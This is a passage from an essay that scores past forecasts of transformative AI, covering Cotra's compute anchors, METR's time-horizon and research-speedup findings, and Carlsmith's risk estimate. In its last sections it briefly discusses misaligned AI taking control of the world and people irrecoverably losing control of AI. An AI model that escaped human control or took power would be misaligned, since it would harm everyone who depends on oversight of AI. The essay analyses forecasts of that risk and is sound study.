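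She later joined METR and kept publishing forecasts in her newsletter. In January 2026, according to a summary of a post from Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year and a 5% chance that it would outperform top human experts in general. She also predicted that by December the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours.

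By February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could already manage 12-hour tasks, though the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) raised the year-end forecast to over 100 hours. For the earlier forecast, Cotra had relied on the trend since 2019 and largely ignored the faster pace of 2025.

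In August Cotra scored ten more of her predictions and found that AI was reaching her milestones about 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several systems had earned perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, which includes the kind of hard problem they had failed to solve in 2025. Progress on other tasks was less even. An AI had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but none was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Epoch AI reports that Cotra came third out of 421 people in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025.

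### One wrong input or the wrong method

Alexander found the report's history encouraging. In his view, progress since 2020 had come largely from more compute, and effective compute had proved a workable measure of it. "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project", he wrote, but a forecaster who had corrected that parameter would have looked prescient. He credited Cotra with discussing which inputs mattered most and letting readers change them, but thought this had worked less well than she might have hoped. Her model still gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as most forecasters had come to expect by 2026.

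Alexander also thought METR's results had ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI could already do tasks that take people hours but had not transformed the world. He confused METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. The short-horizon anchor has a median of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. If effective compute has kept growing at the measured rate, the largest runs of 2026 reached about 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, so the anchor has not yet been tested.

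A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that AI progress had sped up after 2024 because developers learned to get better results by using more compute for each answer. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. On this view, the change was the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted, and Cotra's model did not allow for it.

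Alexander accepted that something had changed in 2024 but thought the change was too small to count as a new paradigm. A commenter on the reply agreed, arguing that answers that use a lot of compute soon cost more than hiring a person. Yudkowsky's prediction also didn't require a new paradigm. He had said that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded early or because researchers found something better, and so far the first seems to be happening. That supports his dates more than his claim that Cotra's method was useless.

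The reply's complaint about the evolution anchor is harder to dismiss. Most of the computation in that anchor comes from nematodes, whose brains have little bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander answered that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing both barely changes the result. The reply compared this to an economist who predicts 2.5% growth after averaging in a chance that Christ returns and a chance that aliens share their technology. Nobody would trust the economist's other estimates, even if the average looked sensible.

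Yudkowsky made a similar point with an old story about an engineer who charges $500 for marking a faulty machine with chalk, $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. In his view, any large organisation can commission a 169-page report full of equations, but the length doesn't help make the answer right.

Some readers suspected that social pressure had determined the forecasts in advance. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith had both later revised their estimates in the same direction as opinion around them. The commenter suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander had looked into this and come to believe it less, because she had so little data on algorithms to choose from. The commenter replied that her 2022 update had shortened the forecast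 in about five other ways, so she had plenty of room to adjust it. Neither could prove what would have happened. Cotra herself had listed pressures in both directions, since most of her friends expected AI soon but a large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse.

A reply under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, evidently by Rohin Shah, gives a different explanation: the original forecast was too late mainly because it left out how much AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative. This omission can't explain the errors up to 2025, when AI did little of the research, but it matters much more to what has happened since.

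### Very short forecasts can miss too

The people who expected powerful AI soonest have not always been right either. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Anthropic had forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%.

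According to 80,000 Hours, AI timelines shortened after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, lengthened during 2025, and shortened again in early 2026. 80,000 Hours thought AI itself had improved much more steadily than these changes in opinion suggested. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast.

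Skill at predicting the next year may reveal little about whose ten-year forecasts are right. In the contest where Cotra came third, the median forecaster expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters who expected this by 2030 scored about as well on events in 2025 as those who expected it later.

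Every forecast based on effective compute also depends on the trend continuing. Some of Alexander's readers thought a financial crash could stop it, or that current methods would stall and bring another long slump in AI research. He guessed that a collapse in investment would cause a delay of only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy up the data centres and carry on, but he said he had not thought about this much.

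### The evidence from autumn 2026

In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that the company's AI had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months, and that AI itself was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called this the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She explained why doubling the overall pace requires a much larger gain for the researchers. Part of the progress comes from additional training compute, which AI does little to increase, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain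 in algorithms:

2<sup>2</sup> to 3<sup>2</sup> = 4 to 9 times as much effective labour

Because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, she put the current figure at perhaps ten, compared with the 12 that Anthropic's staff had estimated. If this feedback keeps strengthening, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who produce the AI Futures Model, changed their forecast within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now think a company will probably have an AI in 2027 that is so good at research that the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model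 gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

Davidson also moved to shorter timelines. In *Updates from METR report*, he distinguished when AI will take over AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating without more hardware (Davidson, 2026). He considered the evidence strong on the first question and moderate on the second. Christiano, who had argued for gradual progress in 2021, went further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI could take control within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

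There are good reasons for caution. METR studied one company over one year and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence it found most informative is mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot check it. Several of the new forecasts rest on this investigation, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A group whose model was badly wrong in November may be wrong again, in either direction. Mowshowitz notes that many people remain sceptical.

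How near transformative AI looks therefore depends on the definition. AI that can do most AI research, the standard Cotra adopted in 2022, may be a year or two away. World output shows no sign yet of the tenfold faster economic growth that was her original standard.

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, Cotra's biology-based estimate of how much compute a transformative model needs will have been much too high, in addition to her large error on algorithmic progress. At the growth rate measured up to 2025, the largest training run would reach about 2×10<sup>30</sup> effective FLOP by the end of 2027, less than one ten-thousandth of her medium-horizon anchor. Even if the pace has doubled since late 2025, the run would fall short by a factor of about 100.

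### Why nobody can score the risk estimates yet

Carlsmith's estimate has moved in the same direction as the timelines, from 5% in 2021 to above 10% in May 2022. But there is no data like Epoch AI's to compare it with, because he was estimating the probability of a single event happening by 2070.

Some of his premises look more likely than they did. He gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and 80% that there would be strong incentives to build them. If both are now certain and his other figures stay the same, the risk rises to about 10%:

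0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

The remaining premises concern how hard it is to align such systems, whether misaligned ones would do great damage, and whether people could recover. Faster progress is relevant to these too, because it leaves less time to learn from weaker systems. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that can take over research, though this is informed opinion rather than a measurement. Shah still considered a 10% risk reasonable in late 2025 because so little evidence had emerged.

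Even the final outcome would provide only limited evidence about which forecast was best. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to assess the forecasts. If 2070 passes without one, someone who gave a 5% risk will have assigned 95% to what happened, and someone who gave 10% will have assigned 90%. That result would favour the first forecast over the second by a factor of only 1.06, and Carlsmith over Soares, who gave at least 77%, by a factor of about four.

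Forecasts for shorter periods are also hard to test. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, the result will fit a forecast of 5% almost as well as it fits hers.
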